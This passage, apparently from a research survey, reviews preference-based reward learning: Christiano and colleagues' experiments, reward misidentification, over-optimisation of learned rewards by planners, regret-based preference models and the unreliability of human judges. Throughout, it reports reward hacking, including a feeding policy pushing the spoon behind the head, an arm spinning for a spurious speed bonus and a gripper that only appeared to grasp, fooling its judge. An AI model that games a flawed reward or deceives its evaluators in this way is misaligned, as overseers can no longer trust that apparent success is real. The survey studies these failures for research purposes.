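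The evidence on human feedback is weaker than the number of tasks suggests. Each synthetic-feedback result averages five runs for the robots and three for the games, but each human-feedback result comes from a single run. One of the researchers also gave the answers for Reacher and for the running robot Cheetah. A single run can't reliably show how much better human feedback worked on Ant, or whether it would fail on Qbert every time.

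Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons. According to OpenAI, the comparisons took less than an hour of human time, while Hopper gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. In another test, Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons for these tasks and also judged whether the results were good enough.

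### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their system one by one to see which mattered, using synthetic labels throughout. The most revealing change was collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, which produced the agent that played endless Pong rallies without scoring. An untrained player loses almost every point, so its clips probably show many lost points and very few scored ones. A reward function fitted to these clips can correctly penalise losing points without rewarding scoring.

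Comparisons of clips were also much more useful than comparisons of single time steps. On the robot tasks, the learner would have needed many more single-step comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of video.

Another change replaced the comparisons with exact scores for each clip, which contain more information. The robots learned much better from comparisons. The researchers think this is because rewards vary so much in size that exact scores are hard for a network to predict. In the Atari games, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better.

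### Accurate predictions, bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what they call reward misidentification, in which a learned reward passes the usual prediction test but a policy trained on it fails.

Their main experiment used Reacher and two tasks in which a robot assists a person, either by bringing a spoonful of food to the person's mouth or by scratching an itch on the person's arm. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded 324 attempts in which the share of random actions ranged from none to all. A program with access to the true reward compared every attempt with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts.

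| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the policy could also have produced these failures, so the researchers scored both policies on both reward functions. On Reacher's learned reward, the policy trained on it scored 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. On the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. The training algorithm had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, but the resulting behaviour was wrong. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

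All the comparisons concerned the same 324 attempts, and the answers contained no errors. Together they therefore give no more information than one complete ranking of those attempts, even though they far outnumber the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used.

More data helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 per cent at feeding, but only from 0 to 1.3 per cent at scratching. On Reacher, the success rate rose from 4 to 10 per cent with more data, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

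Cheetah was an exception. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward network's inputs. With the largest data set, the learned reward correctly gave the good policy a much higher score (816) than the policy trained on the learned reward (191). The second policy's poor performance was therefore due to the training algorithm. Misidentification thus seems less likely when the goal is simple and can be measured directly from the network's inputs.

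### A spoon behind the head

The feeding error shows how a reward function can be almost perfectly accurate and still be wrong. The true reward penalises the spoon's distance from the mouth. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. If we ignore the other factors, the true reward is −|x|, but the network learned something closer to x.

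| Spoon position | True reward, −\|x\| | Learned reward, x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 |

The two formulas give the same reward everywhere in front of the face, so no comparison limited to that region can distinguish them. A policy trained on the second formula moves the spoon to the mouth, then past it and behind the person's head.

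In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the force at the joints, but the network's input also included joint speed. Fast movement coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the recordings, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. The policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any recording. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed. At the recorded speeds of up to 5, it adds at most 0.5 to the reward, but at a speed of 50 it adds 5, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. In the scratching task, the network gave too much weight to the movements of two joints, and the end of the arm turned in circles near the itch.

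### What makes the problem worse

Tien and colleagues then varied one condition at a time. Performance on Reacher improved drastically when they removed the inputs irrelevant to the true reward, and fell almost linearly as they put them back. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help on the feeding task, because the true reward uses the misleading quantity there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

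Two imperfect simulated raters also led to far worse policies than a perfect one did, although test accuracy was at least as high. One followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. The other skipped any pair in which both attempts were poor.

The first of these results seems to conflict with the theory, in which errors of this kind reveal how large the rewards are, but the theory assumes unlimited comparisons. Whole attempts usually differ so much in total reward that mistakes are rare. With at most a few thousand comparisons, there may be too few mistakes to reveal much about the size of the rewards, but enough to mislead the network.

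Reward learning did even worse when part of the situation was hidden. In one version of the feeding task, the reward network's inputs left out the food's position. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time. A policy with the same limited inputs but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, so those inputs were enough for performing the task but not for learning its reward. With full inputs, the learned reward led to 97.3 per cent success in this experiment, compared with 60.3 per cent in the main one, so the feeding failure isn't inevitable. Feeding was also the only task in which larger reward networks steadily improved results, and they did so only with the largest data set.

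Scratching was difficult for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all this information but never combined it correctly. Adding a single input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened raised performance sharply. But someone has to know to add this input, which is close to knowing the reward function.

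### Why test accuracy gives no warning

With each of these errors, the network overrates some unfamiliar state, and training then leads the policy there. The test comparisons can't reveal the error because they come from the same pool of attempts as the other comparisons.

Tien and colleagues confirmed this with EPIC, Gleave and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect answers on the attempts used for fitting (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that policies visited in training (0.164 against 0.130).

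*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related argument about language models. If a network can't represent the true reward exactly, its best approximation depends on the data it is fitted to. The best fit for an old policy's behaviour is therefore generally not the best fit for a new policy's behaviour, even with unlimited comparisons.

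Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found the same problem without training a policy on the learned reward. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. At every time step, their program simulates 256 variations on what a policy that copies recorded behaviour would do. It adds up the learned reward for each variation and carries out the first action of a weighted average of them. A setting controls how strongly the average favours the higher-scoring plans.

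One task is to open a drawer with a simulated robot arm. The copying policy opened it in 10 out of 10 runs. One of the researchers then judged 300 pairs of clips without seeing the true reward. The answers matched the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the pairs the researcher could decide, and the learned reward correctly predicted 97 per cent of unseen answers. But when the program searched hard for plans with a high learned reward, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

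The explanation is the 55 pairs that the person couldn't decide. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, or dropped 55 pairs at random, the drawer opened in 6 out of 10 runs. When they kept only the 245 pairs the person could decide, it never opened, even with all of them in the true order. The planner has to choose between very similar plans, so it needs the close distinctions that people find hardest. This is direct evidence of a drawback in methods that deliberately ask people only easy questions.

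Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on the damage. Let σ be the standard deviation of the learned reward's errors across the plans, and let s measure how unevenly the program weights them. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s

where the gain is the improvement over weighting all the plans equally. If the program spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the learned totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 256 plans will score about 2.8 above the average. Choosing it makes s about 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. Averaging the best 64 plans gives a predicted gain of only 1.27, but s falls to 1.73 and the guaranteed gain is 1.27 − 0.87 = 0.40. Searching less aggressively is therefore safer in the worst case. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the learned totals, no amount of searching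 guarantees a benefit.

The relevant σ is the one for the planner's own plans, and ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it. A drawer reward fitted to 500 synthetic labels was 88 per cent accurate on unseen pairs, but its correlation with the true reward across the planner's plans was only 0.07.

Learned rewards don't always fail under harder search. In a window-opening task, searching harder improved the result with every number of labels tried. The drawer task also became safe for harder search with 2,000 synthetic labels, but a plate-sliding task did not.

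### Asking again as the policy changes

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting comparisons during training, and both the Pong experiment and the robot tasks support it. In Christiano and colleagues' version of Reacher, a reward learned from 700 labels nearly matched the true reward, whereas in Tien and colleagues' version, a reward learned from 52,326 labels failed.

Tien and colleagues also tried fresh comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly, even though the reward network's test error stayed very low. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared these with each other and with the old attempts, and then continued training both the reward network and the policy. They describe the experiment as preliminary. The mixture of data may partly explain why their result differs from that of Christiano and colleagues. Tien and colleagues added the new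 comparisons to all the old ones, while Christiano and colleagues took only a quarter of their robot comparisons from the untrained policy. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight.

Bakshi and Bose had more success by spending half of their 500 synthetic labels on behaviour that the planner produced. The average true reward in the drawer task rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 out of 10 runs, up from 11 out of 20. When they also penalised uncertainty, the drawer opened every time and the average reward reached 975, above the copying policy's 898. This was the most effective remedy they tested.

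Repeated rounds have limits in language models too. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated these rounds with a known true reward. Each round reduced the damage from optimising the learned reward too hard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the damage never disappeared.

### Choosing more revealing comparisons

Another remedy is to choose comparisons that separate the real goal from whatever happens to accompany it. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds to test this. In some, the machine carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where it walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A network may therefore learn to reward still water, which the machine can produce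 by stopping anywhere.

One method ranks recorded attempts from best to worst. It picks the attempt whose place in the ranking would reveal most about the reward network, and finds that place by asking for a few comparisons. This shows how the attempt compares with all the others without further questions. In a grid with lava to avoid, the average true return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. But in a task that required walking to the right door, every method did badly. The researchers ran each task only five times and describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method also relies on fairly consistent answers, since one mistake can put an attempt in the wrong place relative to many others.

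Choosing informative pairs is not enough on its own. In the same tests, a standard method that chose informative pairs but did not use the ordering was often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary preference learning. One reason, according to *OPRIDE* (2026), is that a question can reveal a lot about the reward function in states that a good policy would never visit, where accuracy matters little.

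*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses people's stated reasons for the same purpose. If a person always picks a large red box over a small blue one, the reason can show that size matters and colour doesn't. The program splits its internal description of each clip into a part that matches the stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains mainly the matching part to predict the choice. When the colours were swapped in testing, this method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives. On new tasks, its policies performed up to twice as well. A stated reason helps only if the person knows what mattered, and it might not have prevented the feeding error, since "the spoon got closer to the mouth" is true under both formulas.

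### Keeping the policy close to the data

Unfamiliar states may cause the trouble, but penalizing the policy for visiting them made performance worse in experiments by Tien and colleagues. They trained a classifier to distinguish the states in the comparisons from those the policy visited, subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar states, and tried four penalty strengths. The policy apparently learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well as errors in the reward.

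In *PAWS*, Taranovic and colleagues restrict the policy more firmly by letting it only imitate recorded clips. They weight the clips to maximise the learned score while limiting how far the distribution of clips can move from the recorded one. In simulated tests where a program supplied the labels, *PAWS* did consistently better than other preference-based methods. The restriction limits how much the policy can improve on the recordings.

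A penalty can instead depend on disagreement within an ensemble of reward networks. Bakshi and Bose compared this with a method that measures the learned reward's errors directly. In that method, they rank 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, check how often the learned reward gives the same order, and use the result to decide how hard to search. The scores below are average true rewards. All the methods searched hard except the copying policy and the calibrated search.

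| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying policy, no search | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Ordinary search | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Search with a penalty for disagreement | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Search on the true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The disagreement penalty worked well in the first column and hardly at all in the others. Networks trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

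Calibration was the safest method, largely because it was cautious. With the human labels, it classified the learned reward as unreliable and didn't search at all. It also scored below the copying policy in every column, so a machine would have done better in these cases by ignoring the learned reward.

The calibration in the table used a ranking by true reward, which a real robot wouldn't have. When the person who had trained the drawer reward ranked the 100 pairs instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them. Someone other than the trainer should therefore check a learned reward, because the trainer may make the same mistakes in both sets of answers.

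### Current results, and who gives the answers

Scores on standard benchmarks look much better than these experiments would suggest. Rajaram and colleagues tested several methods on six sets of recordings of simulated robots, using between 100 and 500 human comparisons for each set. On the usual scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Averaged over the six sets, policies scored 76.2 when trained on the true reward, 76.8 when trained with *Preference Transformer*, and 77.8 when trained with the team's own method.

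These scores aren't good evidence that the learned rewards were right. On one set of Hopper recordings, the *Preference Transformer* reward had almost no correlation with the true reward (−0.09), yet the policy trained on it scored 89.6, compared with 80.8 for the policy trained on the true reward. The recordings included a lot of expert behaviour, and the training algorithm was designed for fixed recordings and discourages actions that they don't contain, so a policy can probably do well in such a test even with a poor reward function. The scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.5 for policies trained on the true reward on that set.

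Programs still label many of the comparisons in this field. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier benchmarks for comparisons had all relied on scripted judges. They collected crowdsourced human feedback for 30 tasks and found that policies trained on it were competitive with those trained on well-designed manual rewards. But when Bakshi and Bose checked some of these human labels, the labels matched the true ranking on only 73 per cent of the Cheetah pairs and 64 per cent of the Hopper pairs. More intensive search on rewards fitted to these labels lowered the true reward for both robots.

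Scripted judges remain common because they are fast and give repeatable results. *SENIOR* used one for its six simulated tasks and described the result as an upper limit on performance, although human judges did better than scripted ones on Ant and Enduro. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds random mistakes to its scripted answers to make them more like human ones. Random mistakes can't reproduce the drawer result, because the trouble there came from which particular pairs the person couldn't decide between.

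When researchers do use people, they often use very few. In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers themselves answered 200 questions as each of two teachers, one who wanted Cheetah to run fast and one who wanted it to move calmly. *LEMUR* notes that this is usual in such work and shows only that the method is feasible. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 questions about opening a window. They could judge by each clip's total reward, shown as a rough guide, as well as by the video. Even with this guide, the established method *PEBBLE* struggled with so few answers. The new method did better, partly because it started from a hand-written reward.

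Larger tests have had mixed results. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converted real-time feedback from 50 people into preferences. Combining the preferences of all 50 produced better policies than expert-designed rewards on the more complex tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared human and scripted answers on seven sets of recordings. The average score was 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with scripted ones. Most of the individual results were close, but on one set of walking-robot recordings the score fell from 108.1 with scripted answers to 90.8 with human ones.

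## Whether people judge clips as the formula assumes

Most of the simulator experiments used programs that compared clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. The standard choice formula assumes that people do the same. Knox and colleagues doubt this, and give the example of two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, while the second includes the lost reward from the scrape. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

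### Scoring decisions instead of rewards

Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which measures how far the actions in it fall short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. If every action has a certain outcome, then

clip regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

The part in brackets is the best total that is still possible after the actions in the clip. Regret is 0 if all those actions were the best available, and positive otherwise. The probability of a choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret taking the place of higher partial return:

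P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

In one example, a crash reduces the reward by 50, a scrape reduces it by 5, and nothing else affects it. In another, a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal six steps away.

| Clip | V*(start) | Partial return | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
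| Robot takes two steps towards the goal | −6 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Robot takes two steps away from it | −6 | −2 | −8 | 4 |

If people judged clips by partial return, 99 per cent should prefer the car that is about to crash, and they should be evenly split over the robot. If they judged by regret, almost everyone should prefer the scrape, and 98 per cent should prefer the robot that approaches its goal. Cases like the robot example are more common in practice. In chess, or in any task where the aim is to finish quickly, the reward is the same at every step until the end, so partial return gives no reason to prefer one clip from the middle of the task to another.

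When outcomes are uncertain, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck:

clip regret = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and then following the best policy, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. The difference Q* − V* is called the action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. A clip's regret is therefore minus the sum of its actions' advantages.

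### What regret can identify, and what it asks of the judge

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the set of best policies, provided that they cover every pair of clips of a given length. The proof is short:

1. A clip has zero regret exactly when it contains only best actions, and no clip can have less.
2. The answers rank all the clips by regret, so the clips at the top of the ranking are the ones with zero regret.
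3. Together, these top clips contain every best action in every state, which is all that is needed to list the best policies.
4. Any reward function that reproduces the answers produces the same ranking, and therefore has the same best policies.

The proof requires only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time, so it holds for error-free answers and for errors that don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Using regret avoids the problems that partial return has with error-free answers, added constants and unknown discount factors.

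However, the guarantee covers behaviour in only one environment, and judgements based on regret leave more ambiguity about the reward function than judgements based on partial return. Regret depends on the reward function only through the advantages, which potential shaping leaves unchanged. If people judge by regret, even unlimited comparisons of clips can't distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Comparisons then reveal no more than demonstrations by a noisily rational expert, whose choices also depend only on the advantages. The theoretical result that clip comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations therefore holds only if people judge by partial return.

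Judging by regret is also demanding. In the earlier choice between playing safe and gambling, the gamble could lose 10, but it is the right decision because it could also win 11. A judge who goes by regret must therefore rate losing 10 as highly as winning 11, and rate both above playing safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

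The judge must also recognise a good decision, which requires some idea of what the best policy would do next. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic when people have less expertise, and compare it to the usual assumption that demonstrators act optimally or nearly so. This is a problem for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Anyone can see that a car is about to hit a wall, but in swarm robotics, where nobody knows what a single robot should do, a judge may have little idea whether a clip ends in a promising position.

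### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the attempt. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins added $1 and roadblocks took $1 away. Participants learned these rules from instructions and by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out, which made it a fairly demanding test for the regret formula.

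The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who did badly in a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons held out from the fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret formula, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the answers people chose. The regret formula therefore describes people's answers better than partial return, but neither predicts individual answers well.

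A second check supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3).

The choice of formula made less difference to the final policies. Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into smaller sets and learned a reward function from each. When a set had about 180 comparisons or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90, the regret formula did so more often than the partial return formula. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return formula's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than random driving.

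The participants had also been taught the true reward, which the researchers needed to calculate regret. The study therefore shows how people turn a known goal into judgements, but not how they judge when the goal exists only in their own heads, as with the backflip.

Regret is also hard to calculate in practice, because a program must know the best policy for the reward function it is still learning, and that policy can change with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated it with a library of policies prepared in advance, which was feasible for a small grid and a reward with six features. Fitting was slower than with partial return, and the loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best result from the whole run instead of the last one.

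### Why the wrong formula often works

If people judge by regret, the success of systems that assume partial return needs explaining. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that such a system learns advantages from regret-based answers instead of rewards, because both formulas add up one number per step. It then trains a policy on the advantages as if they were rewards.

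For the robot on its way to the goal, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A policy trained with these values as rewards goes straight to the goal. In general, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage, so the best policies stay the same. Training can even be faster than with the true reward, because the reward at each step immediately reflects whether the action was good. This is a case of potential shaping, with V* as the potential.

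Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point of the reward, which is dangerous. If the program's estimates are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away loses only 0.5, so the robot can keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with synthetic answers based on regret. They compared policies trained on the learned advantages as rewards with policies that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in only 75 runs. They had predicted which policy would do better based on whether going round in a loop earned or lost reward, and they were right in 73 of the 75. As a partial remedy, they suggest extending clips past the end of an attempt with steps whose true reward is 0, which pulls the estimates towards the right zero point. They still warn against relying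 on partial return, because a bias towards or against finishing often remains.

### Learning the policy directly

If the answers reveal advantages, a program may not need a reward function at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used a version of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the best policy π* and the advantages A* determine each other:

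A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The researchers put the right-hand side into the regret formula and adjusted the policy until it predicted people's choices. With α at 1 and no discounting, the probability of preferring clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the policy would take all the actions in each clip. If the policy gives the two actions in clip 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and those in clip 2 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, then p₁ is 0.25, p₂ is 0.05, and the predicted preference for clip 1 is 83 per cent. The zero point takes care of itself, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

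Hejna and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy if it has unlimited answers that follow the regret formula. With limited data, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in no clip. The researchers therefore give the rejected clip less weight, which steers the policy towards actions in the data.

They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using synthetic labels based on regret. With sparse labels and measurements of the arm and objects as input, it beat a standard method that learns a reward first on five of the six tasks. With sparse labels and camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks, but the new one trained 1.6 times as fast and needed less than a quarter as many parameters. Because the labels were generated from the regret formula, these results are not evidence that people judge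 clips by regret.

Tests with human answers gave mixed results. Hejna and colleagues used the sets of 100 or 500 comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. Their method scored higher than *Preference Transformer* on one set of Hopper recordings (109.1 versus 86.7) but lower on one set of recordings of a walking robot (48.3 versus 76.6). They suggest that the regret formula may not fit the walking data, because a single person had given those answers by following rules planned in advance. The right formula may therefore depend on who is judging and how. Others have since built on the method, including *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which measures the policy's probabilities against those of a reference policy.

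### Changing the judges to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried instead to make people's judgements fit a chosen formula. Most of their experiments used the delivery van, and all participants again learned the true reward first.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or its regret on the screen but were not told to use the number. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two scores, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named the score. The third repeated this training, but participants made their judgements in a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. The fourth changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which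 path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers that each score predicted correctly, first for the control group and then for the group pushed towards that score. People could also answer "same", so always guessing left or right would be correct less than 50 per cent of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Partial return | Regret | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
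| Score shown on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% | 39 to 43 |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% | 10 |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% | 10 |
| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% | 9 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return in all four control groups, which supports the 2022 finding. Because regret already fit the answers well, there was less room for improvement when the researchers pushed people towards it. Participants also seemed to find regret more natural. In the second experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

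Working out regret step by step is tiring, though. In the spaceship experiment, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained on partial return, and they rated themselves worse at working out their score (4.6 versus 6.0 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this fatigue explains why the training didn't carry over to the new game, and they suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead.

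A fifth experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Asking about better decision-making lowered the share of answers that the regret formula predicted from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider the outcome as well. It made their answers fit the regret formula significantly better on one measure, although the researchers were aiming for a different formula.

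Answers that fit a formula better usually led to better policies, but not always. Training people to judge by partial return in the original game made their answers fit that formula much better, yet the learned rewards often produced poor policies. The clips were mostly random and rarely included pairs in which one attempt ends early, which are needed to determine the goal from partial-return judgments. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of that kind improved the results.

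These experiments were small, and their participants were heavily selected. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the second experiment and 33 of 60 from the fourth, mostly to ensure that the rest understood the game and paid attention. In the second, they excluded only 1 of 11 people trained on regret but 9 of 19 in each of the other groups, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. Showing the scores on screen had large effects, but it requires the true reward, which nobody has in a real application. Changing the wording of the question is easiest but had the smallest effects.

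### What the judge cannot see

Partial return and regret both assume that the judge knows what happened in the clip. A judge who doesn't may prefer a clip that only looks successful, as with the simulated gripper that OpenAI described, which only appeared to grasp its object.

Neither formula can correct this kind of mistake. Christiano and colleagues' system allows for random answers, but this only covers occasional slips, which partly cancel out over many comparisons. The mistake about the gripper was the same every time, so more answers would only have reinforced the wrong reward. Training then makes such errors more frequent, because the policy learns to repeat whatever the judge mistakes for success. Adding white lines to make depth easier to judge solved the problem, but somebody first had to notice that the robot wasn't holding anything.

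Less dramatic oversights are common. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 12 people after they had compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. One participant had missed a small collision between the can and the table. Several said they knew too little about robots to judge some details, such as which joints use the most power. All 12 put either safety or efficiency first, but two of the quantities they said they would consider, contact force and power use, can't be seen in a video.

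The standards also changed over time. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he assumed the robot couldn't pick it up again. After seeing the robot do so, he gave collisions a lower priority. Both choice formulas assume that all the answers reflect one fixed reward function, but his early and late answers reflected different ones.

### Tired, inconsistent and overconfident

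Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to help with these problems. It marks collisions and other key moments in the videos, points out unusual measurements, starts with pairs that show a wide range of behaviour, and suggests a break when someone answers inconsistently. They tested it with 42 people, half of whom instead used a plain interface with two videos side by side. Each person compared 105 different pairs and saw ten of them again without being told.

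People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79 per cent of the time with the plain interface and 89 per cent with the new one, but the work took about 31 minutes with the new interface instead of 23. If each answer has a fixed chance of differing from a person's settled preference, and "same" answers are ignored, these rates of agreement correspond to error rates of about 12 and 6 per cent.

The standard formula allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts that people will waver over close pairs. If someone has a 73 per cent chance of preferring one clip, the formula predicts that they will give the same answer twice only 61 per cent of the time. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, because a judge who never notices collisions can give the same wrong answer every time.

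People were poor at telling how well they were doing. One group was clearly less consistent than the other, but both reported confidence above the middle of the scale, with no significant difference between them. The groups also did not differ in how much they thought they might be overlooking details. Asking judges how sure they are may therefore be a weak way to find bad answers.

Boredom adds to the problem. In the interviews, three of the 12 participants described the work as boring or mentally exhausting after 36 pairs, and one called it "incredibly tedious". Christiano and colleagues asked for 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, but split them among several contractors.

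Judges can disagree with each other, which may be one reason human answers did worse than synthetic ones in most of those games. How much they disagree depends on the question. In *AlignDiff* (2023), three annotators compared the movements of simulated robots. They agreed well on concrete qualities, for which they had detailed guidelines, but less on how human the movement looked. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people judged simulated robot hands, and most of their average scores for groups of policies agreed. They saw different samples of clips, so some of the disagreement may have come from the clips rather than from taste.

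A single learned reward has to average over differences between judges. Averaging helps if they disagree because a minority missed a collision, but if they want different things, the average may suit none of them. People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who knew their answers would train an AI system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

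### Demonstrators make mistakes too

Demonstrations are not necessarily more reliable than comparisons, because demonstrators need skill as well as judgement. Even the expert helicopter pilot flew too unevenly for any single flight to serve as a target. People can also misjudge their own driving, so their demonstrations and comparisons may both be unreliable.

The recordings that Lyu and colleagues used suggest that successful demonstrations can still differ a lot in quality. The team started from a public collection of successful can-moving runs, including 200 by proficient operators and 300 from a set recorded by several people. They kept the runs that also succeeded in their own version of the task, stayed above the tables and, if recorded by a person, lasted no more than eight seconds. All 200 of the proficient operators' runs passed, but only 117 of the other 300 did. The filter was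 meant to produce suitable videos, not to measure skill, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much operators vary.

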